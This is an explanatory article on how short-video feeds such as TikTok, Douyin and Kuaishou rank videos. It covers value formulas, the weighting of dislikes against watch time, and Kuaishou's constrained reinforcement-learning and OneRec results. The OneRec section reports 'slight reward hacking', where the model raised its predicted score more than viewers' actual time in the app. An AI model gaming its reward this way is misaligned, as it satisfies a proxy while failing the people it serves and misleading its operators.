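# Engagement optimisation in short-video feeds: watch time, likes, dislikes and user wellbeing

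## How a short-video feed scores videos

Short-video apps show clips of a few seconds to a few minutes, one at a time, across the whole screen of a phone. The best known are TikTok and its Chinese version Douyin (both made by ByteDance), Kuaishou, Facebook Reels and YouTube Shorts. TikTok says in its public introduction to its recommendation system that it has an audience of more than one billion people a month. People mostly chose what to watch on older video sites, but in these apps a recommender system, the software that selects content for each user, chooses for them. It predicts how the viewer will react to each of many candidate videos, adds the predictions for each video into one score, and plays one of the highest-scoring videos.

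The reactions that go into the score are forms of engagement, meaning things users observably do with a video, such as watching it, liking it, commenting on it, sharing it or following its author. Apps can easily record enormous amounts of engagement, but it differs from whether people enjoyed the video or benefited from watching it. A feed that increases one reaction can also increase another that nobody wanted.

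A woman on a train watches 12 seconds of a 40-second cooking clip, then swipes up, and another video starts. Although she pressed no button, the app has recorded her account, the clip, how long she watched, and that she didn't like, comment on or share it. Companies describe much the same sequence of steps for choosing the next video.

### From a hundred million uploads to one video

Douyin's users upload more than 100 million items a day, according to 心月 (2026), in *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示*, a Chinese news report on Douyin's interactive online demonstration of its feed. No company could run a detailed prediction on every item each time a viewer swipes, so the first step, retrieval, narrows the pool using little computation.

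TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) outlines the "two-tower" model that Douyin uses to retrieve videos. One neural network turns the app's data about the user into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each video. The system then picks the videos whose lists are closest to the user's. This is fast because the system can compute the videos' lists in advance and then only has to compare distances. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public description updated in March 2025, covers Facebook's Video tab, which shows reels alongside other video. A lightweight model selects about 1,000 videos, and the system calculates a relevance score for the top 200.

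The system then makes a separate estimate for each reaction. TikTok estimates how likely the viewer is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip the video, save it as a favourite, mark it "Not Interested", follow its author or tap its soundtrack. It also estimates how likely the viewer is to spend a given amount of time on the video. Meta's estimates include whether someone will watch for more than 30 seconds and whether they will hide the video, report it or click "Show less". Each estimate has its own inputs. Those for hiding and reporting include how many times this person has dismissed videos and how many times people have dismissed this one.

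None of this requires the software to understand what a video is about. *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (王, 2025) cites the Douyin engineer Liu Chang, who explains that the company hardly relies on tags and directly estimates what each user will do with each item, contrary to the common belief that Douyin tags every video and user and then matches the tags. Douyin's ranking model is a "Wide & Deep" network, in which a shallow part memorises which features have occurred together in past data and a deep part generalises to combinations that have seldom or never occurred. Douyin's website refers to "correlations between user behaviour and content features" rather than understanding, as quoted in Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*.

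The system now has a dozen or more predictions for each candidate, and it uses the value formula to combine them into one number for sorting. It multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight, a number that represents how much the company values that reaction, and adds up the results.

The feed usually shows the video with the highest score, but other rules can change the selection. TikTok replaces high-ranking videos that are too similar to each other, for instance because they use the same sound, and never recommends videos from accounts of people under 16. Visitors to Douyin's demonstration can use a slider for random disturbance to turn a uniform list of recommendations into a varied one.

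A viewer's reactions to each video become training data. Douyin describes its updates as working at "minute level", according to Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025), so her reactions may change what she sees within the same session. Fast updates don't fix a weakness in this loop, which is that the system observes reactions only to the videos it has shown. A viewer who lingers on one sort of clip gets more of that sort, and so more chances to linger. The European Commission included this loop in its preliminary findings against TikTok in November 2026 because the repeated content may concern sadness, isolation or body image, according to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026).

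### Dense and sparse signals

A signal is a kind of recorded reaction that the system can learn from, and some signals are much more common than others. Watch time, the number of seconds a user spends on a video, is a dense signal because every view has one. Likes, comments, shares and follows are sparse because most views pass without any of them. Dislikes, the explicit negative reactions, are often sparser still. To register one on TikTok, a user has to press and hold on the video and then choose "Not interested" from a menu, which takes longer than swiping to the next video.

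Engineers also divide signals into implicit and explicit ones. The system infers implicit signals from behaviour, such as staying to watch, while users give explicit signals deliberately, with a like or a "Not interested". This division only partly matches the one between dense and rare signals. Watch time and tapping an author's picture are both implicit, but watch time is dense and the taps are comparatively rare.

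Short clips add to the imbalance. Someone who watches each video for 20 seconds produces 180 watch times in an hour, but may go a week without disliking anything. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the short format as an advantage because more clips an hour provide more data about each person's taste.

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal tested how much that data reveals about a user's interests. Its reporters created more than 100 automated accounts with interests such as yoga, forestry or extreme sports, and TikTok's feed settled on most of those interests in under two hours. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm* reports that watch time, including whether an account clicked away, paused or watched again, mattered most. TikTok replied that bots do not represent real users, who have diverse interests.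 That is a fair point about how narrow a real person's feed would become, but it does little to weaken the finding about watch time. The test does not reveal how much weight TikTok gives watch time, because a signal that arrives with every view can dominate a ranking even when its weight is small.

### The 2021 TikTok document

The first public look at a formula came in December 2021, when the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described an internal company document. TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written it for colleagues without technical training, reportedly under the title "TikTok Algo 101". An employee gave it to the paper out of concern about "sad" content and content that could encourage self-harm, and TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. Gizmodo reprinted the equation, which in slightly tidier notation runs:

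P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the letters. *What Makes TikTok Tick* gives the natural reading, in which P is the predicted probability that this user will like the video, comment on it or play it at all, E is the estimated playing time, and V is the value the company places on each of these. Playing time needs a different kind of estimate because it is an amount, while a like either happens or does not. The document itself described the equation as "highly simplified" and said the one in use was much more complicated but followed the same logic.

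According to Smith, the document listed four goals, "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value", and gave adding daily active users as the ultimate aim. To achieve this, TikTok optimised two closely related measures, the time people spend in the app and retention, which is whether they come back on later days. A flowchart in the document traced both in large part to interactions such as likes and comments. On that account, a like earns points because people who like things tend to stay and return, and the values in the formula are the company's estimate of how much each reaction contributes to time spent and retention.

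All four terms in the simplified equation add to the score, and none subtracts points for a dislike. The document also suggested other corrections, such as a bonus for creators the user had watched before and a penalty for categories she had already seen that day, to prevent boredom. The computer scientist Julian McAuley, who reviewed the document for the Times, found that it gave little detail on how TikTok made its predictions. FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes him calling the engine "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" and attributing TikTok's edge to the volume of its data and to users who readily accept what an algorithm picks for them.

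The equation is five years old and is now a historical record. TikTok's more recent public introduction lists skipping and "Not Interested" among its main predictions, so the company now at least estimates negative reactions. The introduction does not state whether these predictions raise or lower a video's score, or by how much.

### Douyin's 2025 disclosure

Douyin, which by Feng's account has more than 600 million daily users, published its own explanation in the spring of 2025. Its president, Han Shangyou, announced a website on 30 March that sets out how the app recommends and moderates videos, a few months after Chinese regulators had begun a campaign against the misuse of algorithms. The core is what Douyin calls its recommendation priority formula:

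predicted probability of a user action × value weight of that action = priority of the video

When there are many actions to consider, the score is most sensibly read as a sum of such products, which is the form of TikTok's equation. Douyin's list of actions is longer. Besides likes, follows, shares, comments and complete or partial views, it includes opening the comment section, returning to a saved video and searching for something related. It also includes dislikes, which lower the score. *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, Cognitive Technology Team's English digest of one of Douyin's own articles, explains that each kind of feedback has a positive or negative value.

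According to Pandaily, when Douyin consisted mainly of 15-second clips, it ranked them mostly by completion rate, the share of views that reach the end. Finishing a 15-second clip is a reasonable sign of interest. But once people began posting longer videos, completion rate put those videos at a disadvantage, because fewer viewers sit through several minutes, however good the video. Douyin therefore moved to a formula with many objectives. Its "value model" now also takes account of creators' earnings and the health of the platform, so "value" in the formula includes more than value to the viewer.

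Neither the TikTok document nor Douyin's explanation disclosed the weights, which is their most important omission. Two companies could publish the same formula and the same list of predicted reactions and still run very different feeds. Depending on the weight given to dislikes, even a slight risk of a dislike could push a video far down the ranking, or dislikes could almost never change the order. Outsiders also do not know how accurate the predictions are, or what evidence the companies use to decide how many seconds of watching a comment is worth. Meta's description lists its predictions and their inputs in some detail but also gives no weights. 王 records a broader complaint about the wave of disclosures by Chinese platforms that year. Observers saw some of them as disguised publicity because they left out the core rules or had no third party to vouch for them.

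### What a dislike has to cost

Which video the system shows next depends heavily on the weights it gives to likes and watch time. As an invented example, suppose it is choosing between two videos and scores a like at 10 points and a second of watching at 0.1. One like then counts as much as 100 seconds of watching.

| | Chance of a like | Expected watch time | Chance of a dislike | Score without dislikes |
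|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 4% | 30 seconds | 0.2% | 0.4 + 3.0 = 3.4 |
| Video B | 5% | 20 seconds | 0.02% | 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 |

Video A scores 3.4 and video B scores 2.5. B is more likely to get a like and a tenth as likely to get a dislike, but A scores higher because of its extra ten seconds of watch time. Watch time supplies 3.0 of A's 3.4 points despite its tiny weight, because the viewer is sure to watch for some seconds but probably won't press like.

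If a dislike counts as a like in reverse, at minus 10 points, A loses 0.02 points (0.2% of 10) and B loses 0.002, so the scores hardly change. At minus 100 points, A still wins by 3.2 to 2.48. Without dislikes, A leads by 0.9 points, but its chance of a dislike is 0.18 percentage points higher, or 0.0018. The videos therefore tie at 2.4 points each when a dislike subtracts 0.9 ÷ 0.0018 = 500 points. B wins only if a dislike subtracts more than 500 points, which is equivalent to 50 likes or 5,000 seconds (about an hour and 23 minutes) of watching.

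A 500-point penalty for one dislike seems more reasonable over many views. Showing A instead of B 10,000 times should add 100,000 seconds of watch time, worth 10,000 points, and lose 100 likes, worth 1,000 points. It should also add 18 dislikes. To cancel the remaining 9,000 points, each of those dislikes must subtract 500.

A rare signal needs a very large weight to matter. A company can truthfully say that its formula subtracts points for dislikes even if dislikes barely change what its feed shows.

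X, formerly Twitter, has published its real weights, and they fit the pattern. It is mainly a network for short text posts, so its weights can't be taken as those of a video app. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found that the ranking code the company released in 2023 put a high weight on the predicted chance of negative feedback. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. Peter Mick, a user who follows these releases, read the early December 2026 version, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, as giving "not interested" a weight of −55.72 and a like 0.708, a ratio of about 79 to one. The negative weight was −43.2 in August. As Mick notes, X multiplies the weight by its estimate of how likely a user is to press the button, rather than applying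 the full weight for each press. The ratio of 79 is in the same range as the 50 in the invented example, which suggests that engineers who want negative feedback to change a ranking do end up with weights of this size.

Very large weights magnify prediction errors, and rarer reactions provide less evidence for predictions: 10,000 views of video A yield 10,000 watch times, about 400 likes and about 20 dislikes. If the model puts A's chance of a dislike at 0.1% when it is really 0.2%, the break-even weight rises from 500 to 1,125 points. A company that had set its weight at 600, believing that was more than enough, would keep showing A. Very large weights also have a commercial drawback, because the app loses ten seconds of viewing each time B replaces A. Kuaishou has measured a similar trade-off in its own feed, where more watch time came with more dislikes.

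### When a measure becomes a target

Watch time is a fair guide to viewers' interest, but it tends to become less reliable once a feed uses it to rank videos. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops working well when people turn it into a target. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but the law applies especially well to ranking formulas because they select whatever scores highest on the measure, thousands of times a second.

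Part of the trouble comes from creators, who learn what the formula rewards. If likes bring an audience, creators gain by asking for them, and requested likes reveal less about the video than spontaneous ones. TikTok's engineers evidently met this problem early, because the 2021 document mentions a penalty on videos that explicitly ask viewers to like them. X has had the same problem with replies. According to Mick, it labels posts that push people to reply, and its stated rule is to leave predicted replies out of those posts' scores, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the rule was already in force.

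The law holds even when every creator is honest. People probably do watch ordinary videos longer when they are more interested. But the formula picks the highest scorer out of several hundred candidates, and many of the highest scorers hold people for some other reason, such as a clip that delays its ending until the last second, an argument between strangers, or a car about to crash. The harder a system selects for watch time, the more such videos it will find. Guillaume Chaslot, a data scientist who reviewed the Wall Street Journal's bot experiment on TikTok, said the feed can find the piece of content that will make someone watch, "but it doesn't mean that you really like it".

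Using more signals makes a formula harder to game, and Douyin's move away from completion rate was surely an improvement. But the weighted sum is still a measure that the feed optimises as a target. What it leaves out depends on what the company hoped to measure. There are at least four possibilities, which we can illustrate by returning to the woman on the train on a later evening.

Engagement is what a user does in the app. She watches a video of a family quarrel twice, and the app records a long watch time. Satisfaction is what she says about a video or the feed when asked. If a survey had appeared after the quarrel, she would have said she'd rather have seen something else. Retention is whether she comes back. She opens the app again the next morning, as she does most mornings. Wellbeing is how her life is going, as reflected in her mood, sleep, mental health or satisfaction with life.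 She went to bed an hour late because of the feed and is tired all day.

In this story engagement and retention look excellent, while satisfaction and wellbeing do not. She could equally have enjoyed every clip, said so in the survey, and lost the same hour of sleep. The app logs engagement and retention for every user at almost no cost. The company has to ask users about satisfaction, and only some answer. Evidence on wellbeing mostly has to come from outside the app, from questionnaires, sleep records or experiments that follow people over weeks. Changing the ranking alone may not improve wellbeing, because if the harm comes from the hour itself, swapping video A for video B would leave her just as tired.

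## Kuaishou: more watch time, more dislikes

Every short-video company has to decide, in effect, how many seconds of watching make up for one dislike. Engineers at Kuaishou, Douyin's main competitor in China, looked for a way to avoid setting that number by hand. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) presents their method, TSCAC, which maximises watch time while keeping other reactions from falling too far. The paper reports that TSCAC went into full production. The engineers also tested several existing methods on logged data from the app. One of these, RCPO, raised estimated watch time by 1.70% and likes by 12.57%, but it also raised dislikes by 28.1%.

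The 28.1% figure is an estimate from old logs for a method Kuaishou did not adopt, and the reported results of the live test that followed do not include dislikes. Still, the comparison suggests that the extra dislikes came from the way RCPO learns, and that Kuaishou could have had the extra watch time without them.

### Watch time with floors

A value formula usually scores one video at a time. Cai and colleagues wanted to count later videos too, since a clip that someone watches to the end may also make her close the app. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from feedback which choices bring the most reward over a sequence.

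The sequence here is a visit to the app, from opening it to leaving. At each swipe, the "state" is all the information the system has: the user's history, her device and location, and the candidate videos. The "action" is the choice of the next video. The "reward" is a list of numbers recording her response, such as how many seconds she watched and whether she liked the video or commented on it. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

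Each reaction also has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every video of delay. At 0.95, a second of watching 14 videos from now counts about half as much as a second now. At 0.99, it takes a delay of 69 videos to halve the reward. At 0, only the current video counts.

Cai and colleagues then state the aim as a constrained problem:

maximise E[V₁], subject to E[Vᵢ] ≥ Cᵢ for i = 2, …, m

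V₁ is the discounted total of watch time, each other Vᵢ is the discounted total of another reaction, and Cᵢ is the floor for that total. The floors limit how far likes can fall, whereas in a value formula enough watch time can make up for any loss of likes.

The preference for watch time was a business judgement. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, an earlier version of the work, that companies compete for users' scarce attention, while a user can share or comment on several platforms. They therefore say that shares and comments "could be sacrificed mildly".

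The usual way to solve such a problem is to use weights again. Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) multiplies each reaction by a number called a Lagrangian multiplier (λ), adds the results to watch time, and maximises the sum. In the original 2018 version, the software adjusts the multiplier as it learns, so that the policy eventually meets the floor. The 2022 paper kept the multiplier fixed, reporting that it was hard in practice to decide how high the floor should be. With a fixed multiplier, RCPO is a value formula that takes account of effects further in the future.

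### Why one critic drowns out dislikes

RCPO and TSCAC are both actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy that picks videos, and the critic is a second model that predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. When a choice turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. The actor learns from this difference, called the advantage, so it can learn only what the critic can detect.

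RCPO has a single critic, which predicts the combined total of all reactions. Suppose people watch a typical clip for 13 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and a dislike subtracts one point and occurs twice in 10,000 views. The critic is trained to reduce its squared error. Watch time contributes about 100 to the variance it has to explain, and dislikes contribute about 0.0002, so a critic that ignored dislikes would do almost exactly as well as one that predicted them perfectly. The total also doesn't separate dislikes from watch time, because 12 could mean 12 seconds of watching or 13 seconds and a dislike.

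A larger multiplier would help, for the same reason that a dislike needed a weight of 500 in the earlier example. But each reaction has its own multiplier to tune, and every attempt requires a long training run.

Giving each reaction its own critic is simpler. A critic trained only on dislikes has only dislikes to predict, and it can have its own discount factor. Cai and colleagues compared the two arrangements on a day of data, using watch time and interactions. The separate critics' predictions correlated more closely with what users went on to do, by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions. These gains are tiny, although the researchers regard 0.1% as significant on this measure.

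### The two stages

TSCAC uses separate critics and also changes how the actor learns. In the first stage, it trains one policy for each auxiliary reaction, meaning any reaction other than watch time. One policy is trained only to increase likes, another only to increase comments. The comment policy can therefore learn which videos draw comments without watch time overwhelming that information, though it would not be used to run a feed on its own.

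In the second stage, TSCAC trains the policy that will choose the videos. This policy maximises the watch-time advantage, on condition that its choices stay close to those of each first-stage policy. Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best policy under these conditions has an exact formula:

π*(video) ∝ π₂(video)^(λ₂/Λ) × … × πₘ(video)^(λₘ/Λ) × exp(A₁/Λ), where Λ = λ₂ + … + λₘ

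Each π on the right is the probability that a first-stage policy would pick the video, and A₁ is the watch-time advantage. The formula takes a weighted geometric average of the first-stage policies and tilts it towards videos that people watch for longer. The multipliers set how far it tilts.

In an example with one auxiliary policy, for likes, that policy picks video A 20% of the time and video B 80%. A brings one second more watch time than the critic expected, and B one second less. With λ at 10, the final policy picks A 23% of the time, so it mostly follows the likes policy. With λ at 1, it picks A 65% of the time, and with λ at 0.1, practically always.

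A rare reaction can count for as much as a common one, because a very low probability from any reaction's policy shrinks the whole product. Cai and colleagues gave every reaction the same multiplier, which they thought more practical for a production system. They tried values from 0.00001 to 0.1 on logged data. Watch time fell as the multiplier rose. The other reactions did best at 0.0001 and worse on either side, so staying very close to the reaction policies harmed even the reactions this was supposed to protect.

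The formula no longer includes the floors, Cᵢ. A policy can stay close to one that is good at getting likes without reaching any particular number of likes, so TSCAC discourages losses in the other reactions but doesn't rule them out.

### The test on 68 million logged views

For the offline test, Cai and colleagues used KuaiRand, a public dataset of Kuaishou logs. It contains 68,148,288 views by 26,858 users. Of these views, 37.7% led to a click, 1.61% to a like, 0.24% to a comment and 0.048% (32,449) to a dislike, which is labelled "hate" in Kuaishou's data.

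The policies under test were never used to choose videos for real users. Their results were estimated by reweighting the logged views. For example, if a new policy would have picked a clip with 30% probability and the logged policy picked it with 10%, that view counts three times. The weights are capped, and the estimate is the weighted average of the recorded reactions.

The table gives changes relative to a policy that imitates the logged one. Wide & Deep and DeepFM are ordinary prediction models without reinforcement learning. The Pareto method looks for a policy at which no reaction can improve unless another gets worse.

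| Method | Watch time | Clicks | Likes | Comments | Dislikes | Dislikes per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the logged policy | – | – | – | – | – | 2.30 |
| Wide & Deep | −0.08% | +3.86% | +1.07% | +3.69% | −12.7% | 2.01 |
| DeepFM | +0.53% | +3.95% | +12.76% | +2.64% | −8.31% | 2.11 |
| RCPO, one critic | +1.70% | +3.23% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% | 2.95 |
| RCPO, separate critics | +1.14% | +3.41% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% | 2.11 |
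| Pareto | −7.4% | +1.87% | −4.85% | +5.22% | −56.96% | 0.99 |
| TSCAC | +2.23% | +4.35% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% | 1.87 |

RCPO with one critic looks successful on every measure except dislikes, which rose 28.1%. A company that tracked only watch time, clicks, likes and comments might well have launched it. Splitting the critic lowered watch time by about half a percentage point, but dislikes fell 8.49% instead of rising. TSCAC did better than both versions of RCPO on all five reactions.

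Dislikes rise from 2.30 to 2.95 per 10,000 views, a large percentage increase but a small change for any one person. Someone who watched 20 seconds of each clip would give one extra dislike in about 86 hours of viewing. Over a billion views, the increase amounts to about 65,000 more dislikes.

### Was a dislike a plus or a minus?

Cai and colleagues never say whether "hate" counts as positive or negative in the reward. Their problem sets a minimum for every auxiliary reaction, RCPO adds every reaction to watch time, and the first stage of TSCAC trains a policy to maximise each reaction. If the software recorded a dislike as +1, the feed would have to draw a minimum number of dislikes, and both methods would reward it for drawing more.

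The natural fix is to record a dislike as −1, which turns the floor into a ceiling on dislikes. Dislikes were probably recorded this way. The results table marks "hate" as a reaction for which lower is better, and TSCAC reduced it. RCPO with separate critics also reduced it, which would be odd if the method had been rewarding dislikes. If so, the single critic failed to pick up the dislikes. But readers have to infer the sign, and if it was positive, RCPO's 28.1% rise in dislikes was what the method was trained to produce.

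### How far to trust the estimate

Reweighting can only reuse recorded reactions, so it has none to count when the new policy would pick a clip that was never shown to that sort of user in the logged data. The cap on the weights keeps a few odd views from deciding the result, but it biases the estimate of how the new policy would perform. The method also averages reactions to single views in situations that the old policy created, so it misses the effects over a whole visit that were the reason for using reinforcement learning.

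The test also covered only the 150 most viewed videos, out of more than 10 million in the dataset. The imitation policy gets 2.30 dislikes per 10,000 views, about half the rate in the full data, presumably because widely shown clips offend fewer people. A real feed chooses from a vast, changing set of videos that includes obscure clips, so a policy has far more chances to pick something viewers dislike. The paper doesn't report how many of the 32,449 dislikes fell on the 150 videos or give margins of error, so it is hard to tell how few dislikes the 28.1% is based on.

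An appendix to the paper gives the best reason for caution. It reports results for the same methods using discounted cumulative gain, a measure that usually gives more credit to items near the top of a ranking. On this measure, RCPO increases dislikes by 2.45% rather than 28.1%, and the Pareto method increases them by 3.83% rather than reducing them by 56.96%. TSCAC still reduces dislikes by 1.24%, but Wide & Deep and RCPO with separate critics each reduce them by more than 7%. TSCAC increases watch time by 0.39%, slightly less than DeepFM does.

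Under both measures, RCPO gets more dislikes with one critic than with separate critics, and TSCAC gets more watch time and fewer dislikes than single-critic RCPO. The directions of these differences seem fairly reliable, but their sizes do not.

### The live test

Kuaishou also ran the methods on real users. According to the 2022 version, 80% of users kept the existing ranking model, and four groups, each with 5% of users, got different methods. The models trained for a couple of days, and then the engineers froze them and compared results over a single day. The reward counted only seconds watched and whether the user interacted by sharing, downloading or commenting. The discount factor was 0.95 for watch time and generally 0 for interactions, the values that had worked best.

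The table shows changes against the existing model. The row for separate critics comes from the 2022 paper. Both papers have identical figures for single-critic RCPO and for the interactions-only policy (the first stage of TSCAC on its own), so the test was evidently the same.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO, one critic | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
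| RCPO, separate critics | +0.283% | −1.075% | −0.519% | −0.773% |
| TSCAC | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |

The paper's own thresholds for statistical significance, 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions, don't support its claim that TSCAC beat RCPO significantly on every measure. TSCAC's lead is 0.07 percentage points in watch time and 0.69 in comments, both below the thresholds. Its real advantage is in shares and downloads, where it leads by about 4 and 1.6 points.

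Separate critics made much less difference in the live feed than in the offline test. RCPO lost slightly more shares with them than without. The second stage of TSCAC prevented the loss of shares by keeping the watch-time policy close to one that was already good at getting them.

The live test's reward did not include dislikes, and its published results did not report them. Other parts of Kuaishou's system may well have penalised dislikes. But the offline test had suggested that a method could raise watch time, likes and comments while dislikes rose by more than a quarter. If the same thing had happened with real users, the published live results would not have shown it.

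### Forced and avoidable trade-offs

Some conflict between watch time and dislikes is unavoidable, because the clips that hold people longest are not always the ones that annoy the fewest. A feed that already makes the best possible choices can gain watch time only by accepting more dislikes, but a feed that chooses less well could improve on both. On Kuaishou's estimates, TSCAC beat RCPO on every measure, so those 65,000 extra dislikes per billion views were avoidable.

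The choice between TSCAC and the Pareto method looks more like a real trade-off. Moving from TSCAC to the Pareto method would lower average watch time from 13.14 to 11.90, presumably in seconds, and dislikes from 1.87 to 0.99 per 10,000 views. Over 10,000 views, that is 12,400 fewer seconds of watching and 0.88 fewer dislikes, or nearly four hours of watching lost for each dislike avoided. A company that treated one dislike as equal to 5,000 seconds of watching, the break-even point in the earlier example, would stay with TSCAC. The four-hour figure is an upper limit, since a better method might avoid as many dislikes and lose less watch time. The trade-off also depends on using the reweighted estimate, because on discounted cumulative gain the Pareto method has both less watch time and more dislikes than TSCAC.

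Comments fell under every method in the live test, which Cai and colleagues attributed to a "natural trade-off between WatchTime and Comment". The evidence for this was thin. Only under single-critic RCPO did comments fall by more than the 1% they treat as significant, and the interactions-only policy increased watch time while comments hardly changed. Two years later, Kuaishou produced much better evidence on this question while testing a new system.

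### OneRec

Since 2025 Kuaishou has been replacing its separate retrieval and ranking steps with one large model, OneRec, which generates codes for videos much as a language model generates words. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *OneRec* that the first version increased watch time in the main feed by 1.6%.

Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe in *OneRec Technical Report* how Kuaishou changed the reward. They criticise hand-set weights as inaccurate, the same for every user, and prone to conflicts between goals. They replace them with the P-Score, a single number that a neural network calculates for each user and video after training on all the recorded reactions at once. Engineers still set by hand how much each reaction counts during training, but the network can adapt the balance to each user.

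The team also tested rewarding only the predicted chance that a user would properly view a video. With this reward, one version of OneRec raised watch time by 5.22% over the old system, while the number of videos people watched fell by 15.06%. People spent about 24% longer on each video, perhaps because the feed had moved towards longer ones. Most of the change appeared before the reward took effect (4.61% and −12.75%), so the reward explains only part of it. In another comparison, the predicted score rose by 5.61% but time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The report calls this "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had learned to raise the score more than to satisfy viewers. Adding the P-Score as the reward raised watch time by 0.21% and videos viewed by 0.17% in the main app.

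Without filters, OneRec also showed many more popular but low-quality clips from "viral content farms", accounts that recycle and re-cut other people's videos. The engineers corrected this separately by reducing the P-Score of such clips whenever their share of the feed passed a set limit. Exposure to these clips fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, went back to direct feedback. They compare how long a user watched a video with how long she usually watches videos of similar length, which removes the advantage of long clips. The top quarter on this measure earn +1, videos with an explicit negative reaction such as a dislike earn −1, and everything else earns 0. They then trained the model twice with this same reward. One version learned only from videos that the old system had recommended, and the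 other also learned from OneRec's own recommendations. The amount of training data was about the same. The results for the main app, relative to the first OneRec, were:

| Reaction | Old system's videos only | With OneRec's own videos |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |
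| Forwards | −2.162% | +3.426% |

Watch time and comments both rise in the second column, although the reward doesn't include comments and only the source of the training examples changed. The 5% loss of comments in the first column therefore came from the method. Watch time rose by less in the second column, so a smaller conflict between the two may remain. Kuaishou's supposedly natural trade-off of 2023 may have had a similar cause to the 5% loss.

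When the engineers sent all of a test group's requests to the new model, OneRec-V2, comments in the main app rose by 29% and likes by 15%, but views of newly uploaded videos without an audience yet fell by 44.7%. The report calls this a critical challenge. The drop mostly hurts new creators, and a viewer might not notice it for months.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, use an idea much like TSCAC's. They add a small specialist module to the shared model for each of three goals, which in the live system are watch time, shares and new videos. No module specialises in avoiding dislikes. Each module supplies a fixed quota of candidates. They use KL divergence to keep the watch-time module close to the general model, which reflects what the feed normally shows, whereas TSCAC kept its watch-time policy close to specialists in other reactions. In a live test, time in the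 app rose by 0.37%, the number of users still active on day seven rose by 0.19%, and new videos gained 2.09%.

### Dislikes in the newer rewards

OneRec-V2 counts a dislike as −1, but that doesn't determine how much dislikes influence the model overall. If dislikes were as rare in its training data as in KuaiRand, about 500 videos would score +1 for every one that scored −1. The engineers also limited how strongly a negative example can change the model, because a dislike of a video to which the model already gave a low probability could produce a huge correction and destabilise training.

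Kuaishou has published a fuller set of weights for its push notifications, the alerts meant to bring people back to the app. *HGenPush* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores the videos that someone watches after tapping an alert. A proper view adds 2 points, and a like, follow, share or comment adds 1. Swiping away early subtracts 2, a dislike subtracts 5 and a report subtracts 10. One dislike therefore cancels five likes, compared with 50 in the earlier example and about 79 in X's published weights.

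The comparison is loose because these points apply to reactions that have already happened, and the system then rescales them within each session. If 49 clips in a session earn 2 points each and one disliked clip earns −5, the rescaled scores are about 0.14 for each of the 49 and −7 for the disliked one. So a dislike can have a strong effect in the few sessions that contain one. When the engineers switched this reward on, forwarding rose by 7.57% and likes by 0.75%. Their table of live results has no row for dislikes, and neither do the live-results tables in the two OneRec technical reports.

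Kuaishou's researchers now set a stricter standard for offline work. In *KuaiRecV2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) released 484 million interactions from 124,000 users and acknowledged that offline results often fail to match live ones. They call a new method an "effective advancement" only if it improves every metric, a test that single-critic RCPO would have failed on dislikes. But rare reactions are hard to test even at this scale. A model's top 50 recommendations included 4.8% of the test videos that users had clicked and none of those they had disliked. This is weak evidence that the model avoids disliked videos, because each user contributes only one test video a day. At KuaiRand's dislike rate, at most about 60 test videos would be disliked, and a model that treated them exactly like clicked videos would have found about three.

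## The dislike and "not interested" buttons

The weight on dislikes determines how a feed treats videos that a viewer would probably object to. A viewer who presses the button on a video is asking, more specifically, not to see more videos like it, and apps can respond to that request in very different ways.

A viewer who presses one of these buttons can't tell what the app does in response. It can stop showing her that video, which is easy because a feed with millions of clips has little need to repeat one. It can also block everything from the same creator, which is a simple rule to apply. Lowering the scores of similar videos is harder, because the company has to decide what counts as similar and how long the penalty lasts. The app can also add the press to its training data, which may change what other people see as much as what she sees. Or it can store the press and do nothing with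 it.

### What a dislike means

Suppose the woman on the train presses dislike on a clip about baking bread. She may be bored with baking, which calls for fewer baking videos, or she may dislike the presenter, which calls for fewer videos from that account. Perhaps the sound was bad, in which case neither change is needed. She may have enjoyed four bread clips already and want a change, or she may be annoyed that she is still scrolling. If she wants to stop watching, no other video will help.

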